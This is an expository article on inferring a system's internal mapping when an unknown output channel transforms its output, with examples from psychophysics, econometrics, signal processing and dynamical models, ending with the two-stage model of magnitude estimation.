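# Inferring what a system computes when an unobserved transformation shapes its output

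## What is the problem, and why do input-output data not solve it?

System identification is the task of working out what happens inside a system from records of its inputs and outputs. There is usually a further step between the internal process and the recorded output, and often nobody has observed it. A person judging how heavy a weight is has to turn a sensation into a number. A biologist tracking a protein inside a cell measures the brightness of a fluorescent marker, which depends on the protein in some unknown way. A language model's test score depends on the answer format and the scoring rule as well as on the model. In each case, the measured relation between input and output may reflect the extra step rather than the internal process.

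Some notation helps. Let x be the input and y the recorded output. The internal mapping, f, is the function from the input to the internal state that the investigator wants to know, so the state is s = f(x). The output channel, g, is the unobserved transformation between that state and the recorded output. An experiment measures the observed relation, which is the dependence of y on x. In the simplest case it is g applied to f:

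y = g(f(x))

Several fields ran into this problem separately. Economists have probably given it the most names. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics alone. He traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that people had misread sound data on pig iron. What looked like an upward-sloping demand curve was really a supply curve, which shifts in demand had traced out.

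### The ambiguity

Suppose that f and g are both unknown. Take any invertible function t, meaning a function with an inverse t⁻¹ that undoes it. Now replace the internal mapping with one that applies f and then t, and replace the output channel with one that first undoes t and then applies g. The new pair gives

g(t⁻¹(t(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

which is the old output, for every x. The internal states differ and the data do not.

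Testing more inputs or averaging away the noise does not help distinguish the rival pairs of f and g, because this only gives a more precise estimate of the combined function g(f(x)), which is the same for every pair.

Magnitude estimation is a standard example from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. People assign numbers to the felt strength of stimuli, and those numbers roughly follow a power function of physical intensity. Curtis, Attneave and Harrington (1968), in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment*, split that function into two stages. In their model, sensation is proportional to the stimulus intensity raised to a power k, and the reported number is proportional to the sensation raised to a power m. The number is therefore proportional to the intensity raised to the power km, and the usual experiment yields only this product, not k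 and m separately.

Say the observed exponent is 0.6. All of the following accounts fit, along with endless others:

| Internal mapping f(x) | Output channel g(s) | State at x = 10 | State at x = 100 | Output at x = 10 | Output at x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.6 | s (linear) | 3.98 | 15.85 | 3.98 | 15.85 |
| x^0.3 | s² (squaring) | 2.00 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 15.85 |
| x^1.2 | √s (square root) | 15.85 | 251.19 | 3.98 | 15.85 |
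| ln x | e^(0.6s) (exponential) | 2.30 | 4.61 | 3.98 | 15.85 |

These accounts disagree about how sensation grows with the stimulus, which matters to psychologists. When the stimulus grows tenfold, from 10 to 100, the sensation roughly quadruples if the channel is linear, only doubles if the channel squares, and grows more than tenfold if the channel takes a square root. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the linear channel, since one could just as well make the internal mapping linear and put the whole exponent of 0.6 in the channel.

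Recording a full time course may not help either. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, consider a substance X that decays at an unknown rate d, while the experimenter sees only Y = h(X), where h is the unknown output channel. If a rate d₁ and a map h₁ fit the record, then so does any other positive rate d₂ if the map becomes h₂(x) = h₁((x/k)^(d₁/d₂)) for some positive constant k. For example, a substance that decays twice as fast gives the same record if the channel first takes a square root. This is the power-function ambiguity again, now in time-course data. It disappears if the substance is also produced at a known constant rate, so whether an unknown channel causes this ambiguity depends on the model and the data.

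In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) make the phrase "data of the same kind" exact for AI systems that report a velocity from a video. The correct report depends on three inputs: the distance an object moves in pixels, the scale on a ruler in the picture, and the stated frame rate. They assume that a system's report is a constant times a product of powers of these inputs, so an exponent of zero means the system ignores that input. Changing the numbers on the ruler and watching the report then measures only the ruler's exponent. A system that tracks the object but ignores the ruler gets the same results on every ruler test as a system that always gives the same number, because neither report changes. Changing the ruler by a factor of 100 instead of 2 only measures the same exponent again. To separate the two systems, the tester has to vary something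 else, and with n inputs the test needs at least n independent variations. Their theorem covers only systems of this product form.

### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited noise-free data of the given kind, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Lewbel asks whether someone who knew the entire population behind the data would know the quantity. Two values are observationally equivalent if both could be true given everything that person knows, and identification fails when two different values are equivalent. Loman and colleagues call identifiability in this sense structural, to distinguish it from practical identifiability, which concerns what can be determined from a finite, noisy data set. Structural failure is more serious because collecting more data of the same kind cannot fix it.

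Identification depends on assumptions as much as on data. Lewbel points out that it requires a model even in a purely experimental setting, because a trial that assigns treatments at random still rests on assumptions about measurement error and about who drops out.

Some combinations of unknowns can be identifiable even when the individual unknowns are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a function of the parameters identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (2020) gives a minimal example in which a quantity x grows at the rate (a + b)x and the experimenter observes x itself. The solution is an exponential with a + b in the exponent, so the data determine the sum but not a or b individually. Similarly, magnitude estimation data determine the product km but not k or m individually.

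Data often determine a quantity only up to a transformation, which means they determine it except for a known family of changes that leave the data the same. Suppose the average outcome is an unknown increasing function of a weighted sum of several variables. Doubling all the weights and adjusting the function to compensate changes nothing observable, so the weights are at best identifiable up to scale. Utility in economics is even less fully determined. We can infer which bundles of goods a consumer prefers from the consumer's choices, but any order-preserving transformation of utility fits the same choices. The family can also combine several kinds of change. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the hidden variables in one class of models of neural activity are identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift,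 which leaves their labels, units and zero points undetermined.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. An investigator who knows only that the output channel is invertible can still tell from the data which inputs lead to the same internal state. If the channel is also known to be increasing, and the states lie along a single scale, the investigator can tell which of two inputs produces the greater state. Ratios between states can be determined only if the remaining ambiguity is no worse than a change of unit.

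Researchers often remove the leftover freedom by convention, for instance by setting one weight to 1. Lewbel calls this a free normalization only when it doesn't affect the quantities of interest. In a study of how many dollars people would pay for a product, an arbitrary scale gives the wrong answer because the answer has to be in actual dollars. Assuming that people use numbers linearly is a harmless convention if the aim is just to predict their ratings, but it is a substantive claim if the aim is to find the exponent of sensation, because the assumption determines the exponent obtained.

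Behavioural data can still sometimes distinguish between theories of what goes on inside a system. In the 1970s the psychologist Anderson argued that such data could not distinguish rival theories of memory representation, such as images and propositions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion, and listed among the fallacies the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. The objection seems right within its scope, because the ambiguity argument applies only to pairs of accounts connected by some t, and only if the theory of the channel is loose enough to absorb t⁻¹. If a theory includes specific claims about the channel, behavioural data can show that it is wrong.

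### Series channels, decision rules and feedback loops

The unobserved step can occur at different points in a system. For the sensation and the fluorescent marker, it is a channel in series that converts the state into a graded output. If g is invertible and the investigator learns it, they can invert it to recover every state from the output.

A decision rule also acts on the internal state, but it produces a choice. For example, a person says "yes" when the state s exceeds some criterion c. If any increasing function t transforms the internal scale and the criterion moves to t(c), every choice stays the same. A single answer shows only which side of the criterion the state fell on. If the state varies randomly from trial to trial, the proportion of yes answers gives the analyst a graded measure and more information, but it doesn't determine the zero point or unit of the internal scale.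 The probit model, a standard model of yes-or-no choices, sets both by assuming that the random part of the state follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Even then, someone who begins to say yes more often may be sensing more or may have lowered the criterion.

In a feedback loop the confounding function is not in the system at all. It lies in the environment, on the path by which the output affects the system's own input. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, worked out the consequences for psychology. (His letter for this path, the feedback function, is g, which has nothing to do with the output channel.) A linear version shows the effect. Let the system respond to its input with strength F, so that y = Fx. Let the environment subtract B times the output from the input, and let the experimenter add a disturbance d, so that x = d − By. Together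 these give

y = Fd / (1 + FB)

The product of the effects around the loop, −FB, is the loop gain. Powers put its typical minimum size at about 30 for people who controlled a cursor on a screen with a stick. With F = 30 and B = 1, the output changes by 0.968 for each unit of disturbance. Doubling F to 60 raises this by less than 2 per cent, to 0.984, but halving B while F stays at 30 nearly doubles it, to 1.875. An experimenter who plots output against disturbance therefore sees roughly 1/B, which is a property of the surroundings. Powers used the term "behavioural illusion" for the temptation to read it as a property of the organism. Similarly, in a house with a thermostat, a plot of heating power against outdoor temperature mostly reflects the insulation of the house.

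This differs from a channel in series or a decision rule, where the output is still g applied to f. With strong feedback, f almost drops out of the relation between disturbance and output. Even knowing B exactly is of limited use. One can in principle solve for F, but in the example a measurement error of under 2 per cent is enough to double the estimate, so F is structurally identifiable but almost impossible to recover from such data in practice. However, an experimenter can often measure or change the feedback function, which is harder to do with the step from a sensation to a number. The pig-iron market was also a kind of loop, since price and quantity each depended on the other.

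### Channels that merge states or change with context

The unknown channel considered so far is invertible, so it distorts the internal scale without losing information. If g instead merges two states by giving both the same output, no calculation on that output can distinguish them, even if g is known exactly. Squaring was harmless in the table above because x^0.3 is never negative. If the states could be 3 and −3, squaring would give 9 for both and lose the sign.

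Rounding, five-point rating scales and yes-or-no answers all merge different states into one output. In an example from Lewbel, a quantity can take any value, but the record shows its true value only when it lies between −b and b, and shows zero otherwise. Even if only 1 per cent of the values fall outside that range, they could be arbitrarily large, so the data place no limits on the quantity's average. Telling the merged states apart requires a different output or a different kind of experiment. For the same reason, Loman and colleagues mostly require the observation map to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, with a slope that is never zero. Otherwise the output could stop changing while the state was still changing.

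If the channel g is fixed, two inputs that give different outputs must have produced different internal states, whatever g is. If g changes with context, this inference fails across conditions, because a difference in output may come from the internal mapping f or from the channel. A calibration of g from one condition also can't be assumed to hold in another. In the extreme case, g depends on the input itself. The data then do not constrain f at all, because a system whose internal state never changes could produce any set of input-output data, with the channel supplying all the variation.

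People may well be systems with such a channel. The psychologist Torgerson argued in the early 1960s that people map sensations to numbers differently under different conditions, and treat the same felt relation as a difference or a ratio depending on what the experimenter asks for. Curtis and colleagues found that judgments of single lifted weights followed an exponent of about 0.75, while most earlier experiments had found exponents well above 1. They suggested that their observers had used numbers more linearly than earlier observers had. They admitted that it was hard to explain why incidental differences between experiments would change the use of numbers so drastically, but found it much harder to imagine that those differences would change how heavy a weight feels. The earlier experiments that reported exponents near 1.5 could not test this argument from plausibility, because they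 had no check on how observers used numbers.

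## What can be recovered when the output channel is unknown?

An unknown output channel g makes the internal mapping f ambiguous because any invertible function t can be moved out of one and into the other. An investigator can still learn something about f, either by looking for features of the data that no choice of t would change or by making an assumption that rules out most choices of t. For example, if f is assumed to be a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant term, then t can only multiply f by a constant, because the result of any other t would not be such a sum. Everything below assumes that g stays the same throughout the experiment.

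### Trade-offs between inputs

Suppose the internal state depends on two inputs, so that s = f(x₁, x₂) and y = g(s), and suppose that g is smooth with a slope that is never zero. By the chain rule, the output's sensitivities to the two inputs are

∂y/∂x₁ = g′(s) · ∂f/∂x₁

∂y/∂x₂ = g′(s) · ∂f/∂x₂

Both inputs reach the output through the same state, so the same slope g′(s) multiplies both sensitivities. Dividing one by the other removes it:

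(∂y/∂x₁) / (∂y/∂x₂) = (∂f/∂x₁) / (∂f/∂x₂)

The ratio on the left comes from the data, and the ratio on the right depends only on f. When f is utility, economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. They can't measure utility itself, but they can use the ratio to work out how much of one good a consumer would give up for a little more of another.

If f = 3x₁ + x₂, then at the point (1, 1), where f = 4, the output's sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1 with a linear channel, 24 and 8 with a squaring channel, and 0.75 and 0.25 with a logarithmic channel, so their ratio is 3 in all three cases.

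This works only for small changes. With the squaring channel, raising x₁ by one unit moves the output from 16 to 49, while raising x₂ by one unit moves it from 16 to 25, so the ratio of the changes is 3.67 rather than 3. The experimenter can avoid this error by matching outputs, which means raising x₁ by one unit and then lowering x₂ until the output returns to its starting value. Under any invertible channel, smooth or not, x₂ must fall by 3. Repeating this across the whole range gives the contours of f, the sets of inputs that produce equal states. If g is also known to be increasing, the contours can be put in order, which determines f up to a monotone transformation. With only one input, there is no second input to adjust, and the same reasoning gives only the direction of the effect.

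The cancellation fails if one input also affects the output by a path that bypasses the state. Suppose people rate the sweetness of drinks that vary in sugar and colour, and they give redder drinks higher ratings even though those drinks don't taste any sweeter. The channel is then g(s, x₂), where x₂ is the colour, and the sensitivity to colour has an extra term that the division doesn't remove. The measured trade-off shows how much sugar changes the ratings as much as a given amount of red does, but it doesn't determine how the two affect taste. The method also fails if every drink reaches the top of the rating scale, because both sensitivities are then zero and their ratio is undefined.

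### Additive structure

Trade-offs give the order of the states but not the distances between them. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed with their theory of conjoint measurement that distances can be recovered from order alone, provided that two factors contribute additively to the state. The economist Gérard Debreu had independently reached a similar result in 1960. These results refuted the view, long held by many scientists, that measuring such distances required physically combining objects, as when laying rods end to end to add their lengths. A British committee that included the physicist Norman Campbell had concluded in 1940 that psychological attributes could not be measured, because nobody could combine sensations in this way.

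Suppose a person rates the discomfort of nine rooms that differ in temperature and humidity:

| | Dry | Damp | Humid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hot | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Very hot | 5 | 14 | 20 |

Temperature and humidity may appear to interact here only because of how the person assigns numbers to discomfort. Going from warm to hot adds 1 point in dry air, 3 in damp air and 9 in humid air. If the three temperatures have the values 0, 1 and 2, the three humidities have the same values, and discomfort is the sum of the two, then the nine rooms have discomforts from 0 to 4. An increasing channel that turns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 2, 5, 14 and 20 then reproduces the whole table.

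The equal spacing of the temperatures follows from the ties. The hot, dry room gets the same rating as the warm, damp one, so the step from warm to hot must have the same effect on discomfort as the step from dry to damp. The very hot, dry room ties with the hot, damp one, so the step from hot to very hot also has the same effect as the step from dry to damp, and the two temperature steps are therefore equal. This argument depends only on whether two ratings are the same, not on their size.

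Additivity also makes predictions that data can contradict. The order of the rows has to be the same in every column, and the order of the columns the same in every row. There is also a stronger requirement, called double cancellation. Write (a, x) for the state that level a of one factor and level x of the other produce together. For any levels a, b, c of one factor and x, y, z of the other:

if (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x)

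If the factors add, the two conditions are a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y. Adding them and cancelling b and y from both sides leaves a + z ≥ c + x. If a, b and c stand for warm, hot and very hot in the table, and x, y and z for dry, damp and humid, the conditions are 2 ≥ 2 and 14 ≥ 14 and the conclusion is 5 ≥ 5, so the table passes. If the very hot, dry room were rated 6 instead of 5, the ratings would still rise along every row and down every column, but the conclusion would require 5 ≥ 6, which is false. No monotone rescaling of the ratings could make that table additive, so the interaction would have to be in f.

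A three-by-three table contains only one such test that isn't redundant once the rows and columns are in order. A four-by-four table contains 16 and a five-by-five table 100, so larger tables are much less likely to pass by chance. Small tables also determine the spacing only if they contain ties, since otherwise they give only inequalities between steps. The full theory therefore assumes that some change in one factor can match any change in the other, and that no step is infinitely larger than another. With those assumptions, the result is an interval scale, like Celsius, whose zero and unit are arbitrary but whose differences can be compared. Noise can reverse the order of two nearly equal ratings, so a real test needs statistics to decide whether a violation is more than chance.

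Passing the test does not show that the factors add inside the system. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that physicists usually represent this kind of structure with a product, and that taking the logarithm gives a sum that fits the same order equally well. In the example, one could assign the values 1, 2 and 4 to both the temperatures and the humidity levels, then multiply. The products are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with the same pattern of order and ties as the sums. The step from hot to very hot is then twice as large as the step from warm to hot, whereas the two steps are equal on the additive account. If discomfort is a product, conjoint measurement recovers its logarithm. Choosing between the two accounts requires an assumption about how people combine the factors, and the weight-lifting test of the two-stage model in the next section depends on an assumption of this kind.

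### Choosing the inputs

Suppose an experimenter controls the inputs and can choose their distribution. Let x be a list of inputs and let the state be a weighted sum of them, s = b·x, where b is the list of weights. The output is y = g(b·x) plus noise that is independent of the inputs, where g is the unknown channel. If the inputs are Gaussian (normally distributed), a straight-line regression of y on x recovers b up to a constant, even when g is curved.

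The proof is short if the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. The regression coefficient for input xᵢ is then the average of xᵢ times y, written E[xᵢy]. The state s has mean zero and some variance σ². Split the input into a part that is proportional to the state and a remainder:

xᵢ = (bᵢ/σ²) s + rᵢ

The remainder rᵢ is uncorrelated with s. For Gaussian variables this means it is fully independent of s, and therefore of g(s), so it contributes nothing on average. What remains is

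E[xᵢy] = bᵢ · c, where c = E[s g(s)]/σ²

The constant c is the same for every input, so the coefficients have the same ratios as the true weights. Integration by parts shows that c also equals E[g′(s)], the average slope of the channel over the states that the inputs produce. If the inputs are correlated, the regression corrects for the correlations and the same constant appears.

In signal processing, Bussgang (1952) proved in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals* that distorting one of two Gaussian signals only multiplies their cross-correlation by a constant. The cross-correlation measures how strongly one signal is related to the other at each time delay. Even severe clipping of one signal doesn't change the shape of this curve, provided that the other signal is undistorted. Bussgang suggested building simpler correlators that clip one signal on purpose,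 so that they don't have to multiply two continuous signals. The statistician David Brillinger later applied the idea to regression, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended it to other fitting methods and a wider class of inputs.

Bussgang worked out the constant for several kinds of distortion. For a state with variance one, his formulas give:

| Channel g(s) | Constant c |
|---|---|
| s (no distortion) | 1 |
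| s, clipped at −1 and 1 | 0.683 |
| zero between −1 and 1, linear outside | 0.317 |
| s if positive, otherwise zero | 0.5 |
| only the sign of s | 0.798 |
| s³ | 3 |
| absolute value of s | 0 |

The even function in the last row is the important exception. It has the same value at s and −s, so s g(s) has opposite values there. Since the distribution of s is symmetric around zero, these cancel and c = 0. The regression then shows no relation, even though the output may depend completely on the inputs. An odd channel can fail too, such as s³ − 3s, whose average slope is 3σ² − 3. This is zero when the variance is one but 3 when the variance is two. In both cases the experimenter can try different inputs. With a squaring channel, shifting the inputs so that the state has mean μ gives an average slope of 2μ, and the regression recovers the weights up to that factor.

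The regression coefficients can depend on the shape of the input distribution as well as on the weights. Suppose two independent inputs each have a weight of 1 and the channel is a cubing function. If both inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, both coefficients are 6. If the first input is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are unchanged, but its coefficient falls to 4 while the other stays at 6. The second input then looks 50 per cent more important than the first, and more data would not correct the error. The inputs need not be exactly Gaussian, however, as the derivation requires only that the average of xᵢ at each value of the state be proportional to that state. *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations* (Schoukens and Tiels, 2016) explains that Bussgang's theorem extends to elliptically symmetric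 distributions and some periodic test signals.

Engineers use the same result for systems with memory. In a Wiener model, a linear dynamic block comes first and a static nonlinearity follows it. "Static" means that the nonlinearity depends only on the present value of the state. The state is a weighted sum of past inputs,

s(t) = w₀u(t) + w₁u(t − 1) + w₂u(t − 2) + …

and the output is y(t) = g(s(t)). A microphone whose amplifier clips loud sounds is roughly a system of this kind. The list of past inputs takes the place of x and the weights w take the place of b, so a regression on Gaussian input signals recovers the linear block up to a constant.

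The channel, g, can then be recovered as well. *Comparison of several data-driven nonlinear system identification methods* (2018) describes a procedure that passes the input signal through the estimated linear block, which gives the state up to an unknown scale factor. Plotting the output against this reconstructed state then shows the shape of g. The scale factor cannot be determined, because g can always offset a rescaling of the weights. Schoukens and Tiels call this a gain exchange.

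So far the noise has entered after the channel. If it enters before, the output is g(b·x + e). When e is independent of the inputs, the average output is still a function of b·x, so the weights can still be recovered up to a constant factor, as long as the new constant isn't zero. But the recovered channel is an average of g over the noise, rather than g itself. A sharp threshold, for instance, comes out as a smooth S-shaped curve.

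The regression also relies on the investigator assuming the right structure. In a Hammerstein model, the static nonlinearity comes before the linear block, and Gaussian inputs again give a regression proportional to the linear block, so the linear fit alone doesn't show which block comes first.

When measurements are very clean, using extremely small signals removes the need for Gaussian inputs. Schoukens and Tiels note that for such signals, the linear approximation of a chain of blocks is the chain of their linear approximations. In a Wiener model, g therefore acts as a fixed multiplier equal to its slope at the operating point. This is the same trade-off argument, with inputs at different delays in place of x₁ and x₂. Such small signals are practical in vibration tests and electronic circuits, where measurements can be precise enough.

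### Using time

An unknown static channel distorts the scale on which an investigator sees the state, but it does not distort the clock. Loman and colleagues worked out how much this helps when the form of the dynamics is known. Take their decaying substance, seen only through an unknown map h, which plays the role of the output channel, and now let it also be produced at a constant rate p:

dX/dt = p − dX

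With production, the level X moves towards a steady state at p/d, where production and decay balance. The earlier condition on h, that its slope is never zero, applies here at positive levels only. The answer depends on what is known about production:

| Production | Decay rate d | Map h | Freedom that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not identifiable | Not identifiable | A power and a unit |
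| Known (p = 1) | Identifiable | Identifiable | None |
| Unknown | Identifiable | Not identifiable | A unit |

The decay rate survives in the last two cases because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Write X* for the steady state and Y* for its output h(X*). Close to the steady state,

Y − Y* ≈ h′(X*) · (X − X*)

The slope h′(X*) is a fixed number, so it changes the size of the remaining gap but not the fraction that disappears each second. The gap in X shrinks in proportion to e^(−dt), so the gap in Y eventually does too.

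For example, let p = 1 and d = 0.5, start the substance at 4, and let the channel square it. The level is X = 2 + 2e^(−0.5t), and the recorded output is Y = 4 + 8e^(−0.5t) + 4e^(−t). An investigator who doesn't know about the squaring can measure how fast Y approaches 4. The apparent rate is 0.62 between times 0 and 2, 0.52 between times 4 and 6, and 0.50 between times 8 and 10.

This fails with decay alone because the steady state is zero, and h may not have a finite, non-zero slope there. A squaring channel, for example, has zero slope at zero, and its output always decays at rate 2d, so the power-function ambiguity remains.

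To recover h as well, the investigator needs reference points on the scale of X. Once d is known, all distances from the steady state can still be multiplied by the same factor without changing the equation for those distances. With p = 1, the steady state is at 1/d, and the level of the substance cannot be negative. Any rescaling would move the zero point, so the factor must be 1 and h is fully determined. This requires records that start at all levels, including close to zero. If every experiment started above the steady state, the investigator could not tell from the data where zero was, and the factor would remain unknown.

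When p is unknown, we still know the position of zero but not that of the steady state. Doubling both the production rate and every level of the substance leaves the data unchanged if h is rescaled to compensate, so the map is determined only up to a choice of unit. In a similar model, where a faulty detector measures a radioactive substance in a decay chain, Loman and colleagues show that one calibration sample with a known amount of the substance is enough to fix the unit.

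Their general result for systems with one variable shows why steady states matter. If the system has no steady state and its solutions extend indefinitely in both directions of time, neither the parameters nor the map h can be identified. The state moves in one direction forever, so we can label each state by the time the system passes through it. We can label the states of any other model of this kind the same way, and h can convert one set of labels into the other.

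More can often be recovered from systems with more variables. In a standard epidemic model, suppose we observe only an unknown function of the number of infected people, such as a signal in wastewater. The recovery rate is identifiable, and if the total population is known, so are the transmission rate and the unknown function. In the Goodwin oscillator, a model of a biological clock with delayed negative feedback, every parameter is identifiable from one fluorescent marker with an unknown production function. In a predator–prey model, however, if the predators are counted only through proxies such as droppings, the rate at which each predator reduces the prey can't be recovered, even when the prey are counted directly. Adding more uncalibrated proxies doesn't help, because the unknown functions relating them to predator numbers can all be rescaled to offset the same change of unit.

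These results assume noise-free data, which matters in the squaring example. Early records give the wrong rate because the channel is curved over the range they cover. By time 8 the apparent rate is nearly right, but the gap has shrunk from 12 to about 0.15, so a small measurement error could hide it. A channel with its own memory is also a problem. If a fluorescent marker fades more slowly than the protein it tracks, the slowest rate in the record belongs to the marker. Loman and colleagues show that the two can be separated in principle, provided that the marker's production is never negative and that the marker can start at any level whatever the state of the system.

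Random variation in the dynamics can help fix the scale. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* considers hidden variables that receive Gaussian noise of constant size at every time step and reach the recording through an unknown smooth, invertible map. Under some regularity conditions, the hidden variables are identifiable up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift), and similar results exist for the internal representations of neural networks. Constant noise helps because a nonlinear rescaling would make equal random steps unequal in different parts of the range. The result depends on the assumption that the noise is constant. If the noise instead grows in proportion to the state, it looks constant on a logarithmic scale, and the method would recover the logarithm of the state.

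An affine transformation can still mix hidden variables. Experimental interventions can separate them if, for every pair, some intervention sets one variable but not the other. The same paper tested this in simulation on three models of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable recordings. Activity decays to a single resting point in the first, accumulates evidence along a line in the second, and settles into one of two stable states in the third. With interventions, a flexible nonlinear model recovered the dynamics of all three. A linear model with the same interventions merged the two stable states into one because it could not represent them separately.

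## Do people's number ratings measure sensation or the use of numbers?

Psychologists faced an unknown output channel as soon as they asked people to put numbers on their sensations. In a common form of magnitude estimation, the experimenter shows a reference light, assigns its brightness the number 10, and asks people to number other lights to match. A light that looks twice as bright should get 20, and one that looks half as bright, 5. Other versions have no reference, and people choose their own first number.

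The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens made the method popular in the 1950s. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, claimed that for brightness, loudness, heaviness and similar qualities, equal ratios of stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation. If doubling the intensity always multiplies the sensation by the same factor, sensation must be a power function of intensity:

sensation = a · xⁿ

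The constant a sets the unit, and the exponent n depends on the sensation. For brightness n is about 0.33, so a light must be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For the redness of a colour it is about 1.7, so doubling the saturation more than triples the redness. Stevens proposed his law to replace the one Gustav Fechner published in 1860. Under Fechner's law, sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity, so equal ratios of stimulus produce equal differences in sensation.

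The exponent describes sensation only if people report numbers in proportion to their sensations. Stevens wrote that the observer "usually attempts" to do this, but people may try and fail.

The exponents also depend on the experiment. Published values for loudness run from 0.24 to 0.85. Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*, review evidence that the exponent tends to fall when the stimuli cover a wider range and to rise when the reference is near the middle of that range. One early review attributed about a third of the variation in Stevens's table of exponents to the range of stimuli alone. Stevens also averaged over people, and Bernasconi and Seri show mathematically why this makes the law seem to fit better than it does. A power function is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and individual curves that bend in opposite directions average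 to a curve straighter than any of them.

### Attneave's second stage

Another discrepancy suggested that the problem might lie in how people use numbers. When people sort stimuli into categories that should feel equally spaced, the resulting scale is usually a curved function of their magnitude estimates for the same stimuli, so the two methods can't both have a linear channel. Stevens attributed the discrepancy to the category judgments, but in 1962 Fred Attneave attributed it to how people use numbers in magnitude estimation.

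Attneave treated magnitude estimation as a matching task, in which a person looks for a number that feels as large as the sensation. If the felt size of numbers is not proportional to their arithmetical size, the matching introduces a second transformation. He put the exponent for numbers at about 0.4, so 100 feels only about two and a half times as large as 10. When a sensation doubles, the person must then multiply the number by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, to match it.

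This is the source of the two-stage model, in which the observed exponent n is the product of the sensory exponent k and the response exponent m. Attneave's estimate gives m = 1/0.4 = 2.5, so an observed exponent of 0.75 would imply a sensory exponent of 0.3. Stevens assumed that m = 1 and k = 0.75.

### Separating the stages by judging differences

To find k and m separately, Attneave, Dwight Curtis and Thomas Harrington asked people in 1968 how different two weights felt. The sensory exponent acts on each weight separately, before the comparison, and the response exponent acts on the result:

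rated difference = a · (xⱼᵏ − xᵢᵏ)ᵐ

Because the subtraction comes between the two stages, a change in k no longer has the same effect as a change in m. The following example uses three weights of 1, 16 and 81 units and compares a person who uses numbers linearly with one who squares:

| Judgment | k = 0.5, m = 1 | k = 0.25, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| Weight 16 alone | 4 | 4 |
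| Weight 81 alone | 9 | 9 |
| Difference between 1 and 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Difference between 16 and 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Difference between 1 and 81 | 8 | 4 |

The two people give identical ratings to single weights. Their difference ratings distinguish them, because only the second person feels the two smaller steps as equal.

The experiment used ten paid undergraduates and eight weights from 10 to 310 grams, each about 1.6 times as heavy as the one before. The weights hung out of sight on nylon lines below a board, and the students lifted them by cloth tabs. Each student first rated the difference between the weights in each of the 28 possible pairs five times, then rated each weight alone ten times. Curtis and colleagues fitted the difference formula to the first set of ratings and a power function to the second, with an added constant in both to allow for deviations at the lightest weights.

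For the pooled ratings, the difference judgments gave k = 0.645 and m = 1.141. Their product, 0.736, is close to the n = 0.746 from the ratings of single weights. This agreement matters because the fitting did not force it. The two-stage model predicts it only if a person uses numbers in the same way in both tasks.

The individual results are more informative than the averages. Two observers, L. K. and C. F., had almost the same sensory exponent, 0.494 and 0.477, but their observed exponents were 0.392 and 0.904. On Stevens's assumption, heaviness grows far more steeply with weight for C. F. than for L. K. On the two-stage account, it grows at about the same rate for both, and they differ in their response exponents, 0.714 for L. K. and 1.919 for C. F. Across the ten observers, the variance of the response exponent n was about four times that of the sensory exponent k, as one would expect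 if people differ mainly in how they use numbers.

Curtis and colleagues also estimated each observer's m by dividing n by k, and found a correlation of 0.96 with the first estimate. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates use the same k from the difference judgments, so an error in k shifts both estimates in the same direction. Comparing km with n avoids this problem because they come from separate sets of ratings. Their correlation, calculated from the published individual values, is about 0.97, so the conclusion holds.

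The small spread in k calls for more caution because it excludes four preliminary observers, who had received slightly different instructions. Their values of k ranged from 0.296 to 1.002, compared with 0.477 to 0.785 among the ten observers Curtis and colleagues included, and their two estimates of m agreed poorly. No power model fit the two extreme cases, and one of these observers seemed unwilling to go above a certain number. Curtis and colleagues thought the instructions were the most likely cause but said they could not be sure.

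The average response exponent for these ten people, 1.141, was reliably above 1. But the researchers cautioned that the average over a larger population could well be exactly 1, as Stevens assumed, because the observers differed so much. The result was far from the 2.5 that Attneave had proposed six years earlier, and it conflicted with studies of lightness and loudness in which difference ratings implied a much more curved use of numbers. The researchers concluded that the idea of a single, fixed response function should be abandoned.

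Later work put the average somewhat higher. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) lists ten experiments by Curtis, Stanley Rule and co-workers that gave values of m between 1.1 and 2.1, with a mean of 1.47. Separate attempts to measure the felt size of numbers gave exponents between 0.63 and 0.75. If Attneave was right that people match numbers to sensations, m should be the reciprocal of these exponents, between 1.33 and 1.59, and the mean falls within that range.

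### Matching across the senses

Stevens replied with a task that seemed to avoid numbers, in which people adjust a sound until it seems as loud as a light seems bright. If magnitude estimation is valid, he argued, the exponents obtained from number ratings should predict these matches. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, note that the relatively few direct tests have confirmed this prediction.

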